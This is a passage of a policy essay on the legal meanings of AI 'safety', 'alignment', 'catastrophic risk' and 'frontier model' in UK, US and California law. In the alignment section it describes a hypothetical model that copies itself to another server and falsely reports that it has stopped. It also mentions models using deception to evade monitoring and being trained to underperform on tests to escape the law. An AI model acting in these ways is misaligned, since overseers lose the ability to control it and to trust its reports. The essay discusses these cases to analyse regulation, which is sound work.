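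The AI Security Institute's later activities fit this reading. It lists alignment among its research areas, along with control and "human influence", which covers how AI could sway people's views. In October 2026, its home page featured a large study of AI persuasion and still described the goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". Research on persuasion is close to the original remit's concern with misinformation.

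Critics saw a larger change. AI Now took the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute linked the new name to Britain's refusal to sign that month's Paris summit declaration, and saw a pivot from "safety" to "national security".

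On June 3, 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The stated reasons were quite different from Britain's. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

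CAISI's tasks nevertheless include testing models for dangers to national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Other tasks concern international competition. CAISI assesses rival countries' AI systems, looks for hidden backdoors in them, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

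In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the result as the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao instead saw a shift towards innovation, speed and competition, and away from reducing long-term risk and keeping developers publicly accountable. Each description fits some of the listed tasks. The testing programme continued, but defending American companies against foreign rules is a different job from making AI safe, and the department didn't name loss of control among the risks. Britain's institute still covered loss of control, so dropping "safety" from both names had different effects on the two agencies' stated tasks.

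These decisions also complicate the theory that technology drives the meaning of "safety". If it did, the official vocabulary should have widened further in 2025, as AI systems became more capable and more widely used, but both governments narrowed it. Politics seems a better explanation. CSIS finds a similar shift in the international summits towards sovereignty, investment and AI adoption.

"Security" also has several senses. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing people or conditions in those surroundings from harming the system. A thief who copies a model's weights has breached its security. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent is a safety problem under these definitions, although both governments now put it under security, by which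 they mostly mean *national* security.

### An Under Secretary for AI Security

Neither institute can order a company to do anything. As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give more power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the same official would receive incident reports and license the private organisations that assess the largest developers.

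The Under Secretary's title suggests more authority than the office would have. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model, and the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that restriction and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

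The bill still uses "safety" in the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event: tampering with or stealing a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. Theft of weights is a security failure in Khlaaf's sense, but the bill classes it as a "safety" incident. Reports of these incidents go to an officer for "security", so either label would mislead a reader about the officer's job.

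The definitions are a better guide to which senses of "safety" reached the bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers harm to people, in the form of death and serious injury, and damage to property, but omits environmental harm, the third kind in safety science. The bill includes loss of control, one of the two horizontal additions that Fearnley and Habli describe, but not discrimination, the other. It also omits mild psychological harm. If a general widening of "safety" had shaped the bill, it would probably include some of the everyday harms.

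The bill also contains a version of the engineers' idea of acceptable risk. Its assessors would check whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it, taking into account the size and probability of both. If two models carried the same catastrophic risk but one was expected to bring ten times the benefits, that model could pass while the other failed. Under a fixed limit on risk, both would pass or both would fail. Safety science leaves room for this kind of value judgement, which under the bill would fall largely to the licensed assessors.

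### The senses of "alignment"

"Alignment" began as a research term and has never had an agreed meaning. In its most ambitious sense, it means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Some people use it for a system that does what its user or developer wants. It is also the name of a stage in training.

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as the last stage of training, which turns a language model into a product such as a chatbot that follows instructions. Before that, developers train the model on trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the internet, to teach it grammar and general knowledge. They then train it on a much smaller set of high-quality examples.

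A common method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose which of the model's answers they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In this sense, "aligned" describes what a developer did to a model, so an aligned model may still behave badly.

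The senses can lead to opposite judgments of the same behavior. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to forge an invoice when its developer has forbidden it to help with fraud.

| Sense of "aligned" | What an aligned chatbot does | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Matches human values | Refuses, because fraud hurts people | Society, or whoever claims to speak for it |
| Does what the user intends | Forges the invoice | The user |
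| Does what the developer intends | Refuses, because the developer forbids it | The developer |
| Has been through alignment training | Either one | The people whose preferences went into the training |

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues named this difficulty in a 2023 paper, *The Empty Signifier Problem*. In political theory, an empty signifier is a word that people with different aims can unite behind because its content isn't fixed. Kirk and her colleagues proposed that researchers state which aspects of a model's behaviour they care about, how they define those aspects and who chose the definitions.

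AI companies use the terms more narrowly, but not in the same way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "misalignment" for an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, including through deception and loss of control. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be "broadly safe", meaning they should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic therefore uses "safety" for much of what DeepMind covers under "alignment".

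Khlaaf objected to this mixing of the two words in March 2023, before any government had passed a law on frontier AI. In engineering, a *system requirement* describes what a system must do to satisfy the people who want it, while a *safety requirement* limits the harm it may do in the process. In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, the system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement derived from it is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

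Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement because it concerns what people want from the system. Developers who treat alignment as safety can declare a model safe because it does what they intended, even though that intention may be the source of the harm. A chatbot that forges an invoice for its user is a small example.

This objection works well against the senses of alignment that refer to a user's or developer's intentions, but less well against the sense that refers to human values, since most people value not being harmed. Khlaaf answers that even well-meant specifications produce unforeseen hazards, so someone must still carry out a risk assessment. That is a good reason to think alignment is not enough for safety, but Khlaaf's further claim that alignment should not count as part of safety seems too strong. A model that pursues goals its developer never chose could well harm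 its surroundings, which makes it a hazard by Khlaaf's own definition.

### Control and deception in place of alignment

"Alignment" reached the EU AI Act only in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law without creating duties. Recital 110 lists risks that international discussions have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital uses the word to mean following people's intentions and ties it to control.

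American drafters have described the same concern without using the word "alignment". The FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms, but "alignment" is not one of them and does not appear in their definitions. The bill lists "evading control" of a developer or user, a phrase that follows California's SB 53, among the kinds of conduct through which a model could cause a catastrophe. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" and the use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert a developer's controls or monitoring.

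Suppose a developer orders a model to stop a task and delete its working files. The model instead copies itself to another server, continues the task, and reports that it has stopped. A researcher might call the model misaligned and ask what goal it was pursuing. An investigator could apply the bill without answering that question, using the server logs to establish that the model copied itself and that its report was false. The copying looks like a loss of control. The false report would also count under the bill if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

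This has practical advantages. Nobody has a reliable way to read a model's goals, so a duty to build models with good goals would be very hard to enforce. A law requiring "aligned" models would also have to specify whose values count. That is a partisan question, as President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing shows. People who disagree about values can still vote for a rule about models escaping control.

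The substitution is incomplete, however. "Evading" and "deceptive" imply intent, but language models also make false statements by mistake. An investigator would need evidence about the model's goals to decide whether a false report was an error or a technique for subverting monitoring. "Loss of control" isn't among the 22 defined terms either, so developers would have to judge whether a model that ignored one instruction for ten minutes counted.

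The wording also selects one sense of alignment over the others, namely that a model's developer or user can direct it, whatever they direct it to do. If a company built a model to defraud pensioners and it worked as directed, the model would conflict badly with most people's values but would still be under control. Other parts of the bill, or other laws, would have to deal with it. In this respect the bill has the same gap that Khlaaf found in the research literature.

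The rule on deception also leaves out evidence about a model's tendencies, because it excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit" that behaviour. This is sensible, because developers would have a reason to avoid such tests if every positive result triggered a report to the government. But a developer is most likely to learn from these tests that a model deceives people, and before anyone is hurt.

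The bill's requirements for safety frameworks don't clearly fill that gap. A large developer would have to explain how it assesses whether each model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". A capability is something a model can do if it tries, while alignment research is largely about what a model will try to do. An assessment of capabilities alone would give the same result for two models with equal hacking skills, even if one reliably refuses to attack hospitals and the other sometimes attacks them unprompted.

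## From existential risk to catastrophic risk

Many researchers who worry about misaligned AI fear most that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, a danger they call "existential risk". California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it instead refer to "catastrophic risk", which can include the risk of an event with 51 victims.

### Why "existential" includes more than extinction

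The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A danger can be personal, local or global. It is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or leaves them "irreversibly crippled". An existential risk is both global and terminal. Genocide is terminal but local, the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, and a recession in one country is local and endurable.

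The term "existential risk" covers more than extinction. Bostrom's definition, as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Forum's example of an outcome short of extinction is permanent global totalitarianism. Bostrom's examples for individuals help explain why the definition is this broad. For one person, permanent severe brain injury and life in prison are terminal, like death, because they leave the victim alive but without any chance of the life they wanted.

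Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, in which an existential risk threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways to lose that potential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value.

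The bar for an existential catastrophe is very high. EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* points out that the fall of civilisation counts only if it is global, and on Ord's account it must also be unrecoverable. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

The two definitions could lead to different conclusions about AI. If AI systems replaced humans and then flourished, intelligent life from Earth would continue, so the outcome might not count as existential under Bostrom's definition. Ord's definition refers to humanity, though he adds that this focus doesn't exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*.

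### Decisive and accumulative risk

Ord also understands a catastrophe "as a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and argues that it overlooks a second route to the same outcome. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse.

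For example, AI-generated propaganda might erode trust in elections while automated attacks weaken banks and power companies. If a moderate financial crisis hit some years later, the government might be too distrusted to respond. Failures could then spread from one weakened system to the next, and civilisation might never recover. No single event would have looked existential when it happened.

People usually distinguish existential risks from "social" or "ethical" ones, such as discrimination and misinformation, by scope and severity. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative view is right, some of the harms that concern Gebru could be early stages of the disaster Hinton fears.

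The argument shows that such a route is possible, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also leaves others to determine where the critical thresholds lie. That makes the hypothesis hard to test and even harder to turn into a legal rule, since a regulator would need to know how much erosion is too much. A law that counts harm one incident at a time avoids this problem by adopting something close to the decisive view.

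### From "extinction" to "severe" harm

In 2023, public statements about AI began to use terms other than "existential risk". In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI". "Extinction" is easier to understand than "existential risk" but covers less, because it leaves out the dystopia and collapse that Ord includes.

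That November, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not mention existential risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which "severe risks" from a model would be intolerable. In a year, the wording had moved from the end of humanity to "severe risks," a term that could also cover an explosion at a chemical plant.

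These texts had different authors, so the sequence is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Campaigners can choose the starkest word available, while a declaration needs wording that both the United States and China will accept. Some people close to the drafting of state laws also kept using the older vocabulary. In May 2025, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, written by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment but said the consequences might be "catastrophic or even existential".

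### "Existential risk" in federal law

By then the term had been in American law for more than two years. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

The federal definition keeps only half of the philosophers' concept. Permanent global totalitarianism is an existential risk for Bostrom and Ord but not under the federal definition, because people would still be alive. It might instead count as a "global catastrophic risk", the act's term for events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The federal definition may be wider than Bostrom's in one respect, since it would clearly cover the replacement of humans by flourishing AI systems.

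The meaning of "existential risk" narrowed before the public argument about AI. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as Senator Rob Portman introduced it that June, already defined the term as "the risk of human extinction". An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2022) in July used the same words, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

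The definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" changed more between the introduced bill and the statute. The bill described them as threats that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide "or lead to human extinction". The statute omits extinction and adds the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. Read literally, the definition could now include a threat to the power grid. Both versions give the same examples, which include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies but do not name AI.

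The philosophers and Congress also attached very different duties to the term. In *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom proposed "maxipok", the rule that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts the rule could use it to decide how to spend a career or a national budget.

Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, to assess and report on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years. Under the act's reporting provisions in the U.S. Code, each report must estimate the risk over the next 30 years, giving likelihood and consequences separately, and list even very improbable threats. Officials must also plan how to meet civilians' basic needs if several levels of infrastructure fail at once. The act gives the Secretary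 no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate these assessments and reports, and it imposes no requirements on companies.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the first assessment at the research organisation RAND. In mid-November, Pielke (2024) wrote in *Global Existential Risks* that the department had published it two weeks earlier, about ten months after the statutory deadline.

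State legislators did not adopt the federal term "existential risk" when they wrote bills on AI developers, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's original RAISE Act contains the word "existential". SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", and New York's amended law, Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act all follow it. Opponents could still interpret a bill that used a different term as being about existential risk, as Representative Lofgren did with SB 1047, although that bill's definition of critical harm started at $500 million in damage.

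### The parts of California's definition

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to satisfy several conditions at once.

A catastrophic risk under the act must be "foreseeable and material", but the act doesn't define either word. The numbers in the definition measure the size of the harm, not its probability, so a developer has to decide for itself whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly attack is material.

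The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment of the model, must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be the only cause. If a terrorist kills people with a weapon that a model helped to design, the model's help can still count.

More than 50 people must also die or be seriously injured, or the cost of damaged and lost property must exceed $1 billion. Fifty-one serious injuries with no deaths would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a separate section excludes losses in the value of equity. If a cyberattack cost a company $300 million in repairs and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million could count towards the total.

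All of this must arise from a "single incident", another term that the act leaves undefined. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
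- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information a model provides if that information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added the exemptions for public information, equity losses and federal activity during drafting. They also folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into this one.

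The same act defines "catastrophic risk" again in its chapter on whistleblowers, but this definition refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". An employee at a frontier developer may therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's published safety framework need not discuss that model.

The act deliberately excludes some harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the act's subject with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Four months before the act passed, the committee's staff had used the term more broadly in a background paper that discussed AI propaganda under the heading "Catastrophic risks". Propaganda is not among the act's three causes.

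The background paper also summarised the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, which divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include disruption of labour markets and dependence on a few systems that could all fail together. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense.) SB 53's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" but not systemic risks, the group closest to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

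### Three events under five definitions

Three hypothetical events show how these differences matter in practice. In these examples, each law applies to the model and its developer, and the developer could have foreseen the danger.

- **Event A:** A model acting without supervision attacks a company's computers and causes $700 million in damage. Nobody is hurt.
- **Event B:** A group releases a pathogen that it made with a model's expert-level help. Sixty people die, nobody else suffers serious injury, and there is little property damage.
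- **Event C:** A model running without supervision tampers with hospital equipment and kills three patients a week for a year, each in a separate incident. The total is 156 deaths. Each would be murder if a human had done it.

| Definition | Event A | Event B | Event C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Critical harm" in SB 1047 | Yes: at least $500 million | Probably, but "mass casualties" has no number | Arguable: no single-incident rule, but "mass casualties" has no number |
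| "Critical harm" in the original RAISE Act | No: under $1 billion | No: fewer than 100 victims | Probably, from the 34th week |
| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | No: not over $1 billion | Yes: more than 50 victims in one incident | No: one victim in each incident |
| Bostrom's existential risk | No | No | No |
| Ord's existential risk | No | No | No |

The original RAISE Act would probably cover only Event C, and SB 53 would cover only Event B. Only the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would cover Event A. A company would have to plan for different disasters under each one, although their sponsors were all trying to address large-scale harm from the same kind of model.

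The "single incident" clause excludes Event C from SB 53, which covers an accident that kills 51 people in an afternoon but not separate incidents that kill three times as many over a year. The New York State Senate's definition of critical harm had no such clause. It set only a total of 100 victims, which Event C would pass in week 34. SB 1047 covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the bill's $500 million threshold as the total damage from "related incidents".

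A prosecutor could still argue that SB 53 covers Event C. Courts must construe the act liberally, and the harm from one flaw in one model might be seen as a single incident with 156 victims. That seems a strained reading of "single", especially when the killings happen months apart.

The state might still learn of the deaths, because SB 53 separately requires developers to report a "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. If the tampering counted as loss of control, the developer would have to report each incident within 15 days of discovering it. A large developer's safety framework must also explain how the company identifies and responds to such incidents. But the framework's provisions on assessing and reducing risk in advance refer only to catastrophic risk, so they need not cover Event C.

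The clause has a sensible purpose. Hundreds of millions of people may use a popular model, and over enough time some model will contribute to more than 50 deaths through unrelated accidents. If a law added these deaths together, almost every widely used model would eventually pose a "catastrophic risk", and the term would no longer distinguish unusual dangers. A drafter could have avoided this by counting only related incidents together, as Mowshowitz thought SB 1047 did, but would then have had to define "related".

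None of the three events is close to existential. On Kasirzadeh's view, Event C could at most contribute to an existential catastrophe, for instance by destroying trust in hospitals shortly before a pandemic. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes such contributions when the harm is spread across small enough incidents.

### The case for a number, and the objection to it

The philosophers' term "existential catastrophe" would be very difficult to use in a statute. A company's lawyers need to know which risks its framework must cover, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One open question is whether to judge an event by what actually follows or by the prospects at the time. Suppose a plague leaves 10,000 survivors with a poor chance of rebuilding, but they succeed. There was no existential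 catastrophe if we judge by the result, but there may have been one if we judge by the survivors' prospects just after the plague.

A count of victims is much easier to apply than a test of existential risk. It also lets legislators act without agreeing on whether AI could end humanity, which matters when their own staff call that danger speculative. Smaller disasters also have some of the same causes as larger ones. Whatever the law calls these events, safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a pathogen would reduce the chance of both an outbreak that kills 60 people and a global pandemic.

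The objection is that a law can then cover extinction, the danger that first alarmed researchers, without naming it. Extinction would usually qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, if it resulted from one of the three causes, because it involves more than 50 deaths. But the definition treats it the same as Event B. Kasirzadeh notes that some people use "risk" to mean probability multiplied by consequences. In that sense, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths comes to 0.06 expected deaths, and the same chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million. SB 53 doesn't require developers to do this multiplication. Under the law, their frameworks "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company can treat extinction as a separate and graver tier or use a single tier that starts at 51 victims.

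SB 53's definition mostly leaves out the other half of the philosophers' concept. A government that used a frontier model to make its rule permanent through surveillance might never cause an incident with 51 victims or $1 billion in damage, and SB 53 would exempt the federal government's lawful activity anyway. The change from "existential" to "catastrophic" therefore added much smaller disasters but excluded some of the largest. A law about AI companies may be a poor defence against tyranny, as drafters could argue, but the definition also leaves out gradual harms that the companies themselves might cause.

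Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in light of new technology and scientific literature. This review does not cover "catastrophic risk", so the law schedules no review of the "single incident" clause, even if new evidence for accumulative harm emerges.

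## How "frontier model" became a number

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and state officials must review that definition each year. When the term entered policy debates in 2023, it meant a model that might be dangerous and had no numerical threshold. A few years earlier, it had meant little more than "the latest AI".

### How "frontier" came to mean danger

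In *Frontier AI*, a blog post written just before Britain's AI safety summit, Nerlich (2023) searched dictionaries and databases for the origin of the phrase. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it recorded "frontier" as an adjective for work at the cutting edge, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. In a news database, "frontier AI" began to appear around 2018, often in Chinese sources. That March, *China Daily* reported a minister's promise to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". A database of academic articles returned only nine results, the earliest from 2019, by Chinese researchers writing about medicine. Nerlich found these early uses fairly neutral.

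That is a small sample, but it shows that OpenAI did not coin the term, contrary to what Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, said at the time. The sense that implies danger does seem to date from July 2023, when 24 people, a few of them from OpenAI, published a paper on regulation.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". It gave four examples of such capabilities: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control.

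The word "could" matters because Anderljung and colleagues thought no model then in use had such abilities, so a definition limited to proven dangers would have covered no models. They wanted developers to assess risks before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be. Their definition also excluded narrow systems, however dangerous, because it covered only foundation models. It therefore left out a drug-discovery program that researchers had already used to identify more than 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such cases better.

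Officials adopted this sense within months. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. The government's explanation of "frontier AI" matched a July blog post by Anderljung and two co-authors almost word for word.

President Biden's executive order followed in October. It used a different label, "dual-use foundation model", but its definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes in full, repeats three of the four examples and omits disinformation. The earlier paper and the order both describe models evading human control "through means of deception". The shared wording is fairly good evidence that researchers' language reached an official text, though both could have drawn on an older document.

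### From danger to rank

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes". Nobody had settled how dangerous a model had to be to count as a frontier model. Four companies soon offered a definition that did not include danger as a criterion.

On July 26, 2023, less than three weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Nerlich records that the companies described frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition covers a model only until its release, when it becomes one of the existing models, and the second-best company's newest model might never qualify.

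The Forum's later wording avoids this by comparing each model with older ones. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" (quoted in Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or assessments of high-risk capabilities. If the best model that has been in wide use for a year scores 70 on the chosen benchmarks, every newer model that scores above 70 counts as a frontier model, even if other new models score higher.

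Brundage and colleagues use a similar test to decide which systems independent auditors should examine. A system qualifies if its scores across many general benchmarks are "no more than a year behind" the best. Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage worked on both this paper and the one from 2023, so the change from defining frontier models by danger to defining them by rank didn't come from a rival camp.

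The commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 also defined frontier AI by rank. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), they describe it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Severe risk was no longer part of the definition and appeared instead in the companies' promises about what they would do about such models.

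Ravindran and colleagues conclude in November 2026 that "frontier AI" still has no single agreed definition. (One of the senses they list is simply "hype", the view of critics who think the phrase distracts people from harms that AI already causes.)

### Danger, rank, compute and measured capability

Most of the definitions in use rely on danger, rank, training compute or measured capability. A definition by danger covers the models that worry people, whatever their size, and in principle it never goes out of date. But it is hard to check whether a model meets the definition, because someone, usually with the developer's cooperation, has to judge what the model could do in the worst hands, and two competent experts could disagree. In the months after SB 1047's veto, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* described the science of safety evaluation as still in its infancy.

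Rank is easier to check, since anyone with access to the models can run public benchmarks and compare the scores. The set also updates as companies release new models and old ones fall behind. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains just as dangerous after better models push it out of the set. The size of the set also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues note that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope.

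Training compute is the easiest of the four to predict and verify, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. More models exceed it as companies pay for larger training runs, and better methods let capable models stay below it.

A law could instead set a threshold for measured capability, such as a score on a hacking test. Unlike a definition by danger, this wouldn't require anyone to judge whether each model is dangerous, because the law or a regulator would choose the test and threshold in advance. A capability threshold also works better than a compute threshold when training methods improve. However, developers can't measure the score until they have trained the model, and good tests of general-purpose models are hard to build. A developer might also train its model to do badly on the test to escape the law.

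### Why lawmakers settled on compute

Different definitions can classify the same well-known model differently. In a 2025 report that Newsom had requested, Bommasani and colleagues described frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Their examples from March of that year included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion weights. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model of that size would need more than 500 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations, about thirty times as many as the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. QwQ-32B is therefore almost certainly not a frontier model under the law Newsom signed three months after the report.

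Despite mismatches like this, using a proxy had advantages for legislators. Brundage and colleagues, who prefer to look at capabilities directly, concede that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies. A capability test would also be an awkward way to decide who must comply with a testing law, since a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing.

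Recent bills in Congress use tests differently, as a duty for developers who are already covered by the law. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Two rival bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

The choice of 10^26 made sense at the time. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models then had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A threshold at twice that figure covered the next generation, which Anderljung and colleagues had told regulators to treat as possibly dangerous. So for a while the number fit both older meanings, rank and danger, reasonably well. But the same paper warns that a definition built on nested proxies, with compute standing in for capability and capability for risk, is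 especially likely to stop serving its original purpose.

The number has since appeared in bills that use other labels. A federal bill from September 2025 covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system". The term means a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

A numerical threshold can also be miscopied. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, gives the threshold as "10✖26". Read literally, that is 260 operations, which any AI model would exceed almost immediately in training. The sponsors plainly meant 10^26, the figure in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

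### How a compute threshold decays

The simplest cause of decay is better training methods. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2024 is over the American threshold, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26. An equally capable model would take 10^26 operations in 2025 and 5 × 10^25 in 2026, so the law would cover the 2024 model but neither of the later ones.

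Developers can also start from an existing model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further for a particular purpose) and reusing parts of existing models. American drafters have partly closed this route. SB 53 adds the compute from later fine-tuning and other modifications to the original total, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, and the FRONTIER Act does the same.

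Distillation is harder to deal with. It involves training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Ravindran and colleagues report that it can give the student new patterns of reasoning, and that the student is much cheaper to run. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". But a student trained from scratch isn't a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's compute probably wouldn't count towards the student's total.

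The third cause is computation spent when people use a model. The developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If a model finds a working way into a computer system in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A hacker can easily tell which attempt worked, so the extra attempts turn an unreliable hacking tool into a fairly reliable one without further training.

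Brundage and colleagues say that computation during use and reinforcement learning have grown in importance relative to the initial training that early rules focused on. The FRONTIER Act counts reinforcement learning but not computation during use. Ansari finds that the EU's threshold and the one in Biden's order did not address it either.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 shows how much a developer can achieve with computation during use. Ravindran and colleagues report that it took around 10,000 AI agents 88 hours and roughly 130 billion tokens of output. Producing a token takes about a third of the operations needed to train on one. If the model had a trillion weights (OpenAI's figure isn't public), writing those tokens would have taken about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 0.3% of the 10^26 threshold. This estimate leaves out the computation for everything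 the agents read, but it suggests that adding computation during use to the existing total wouldn't fix the threshold.

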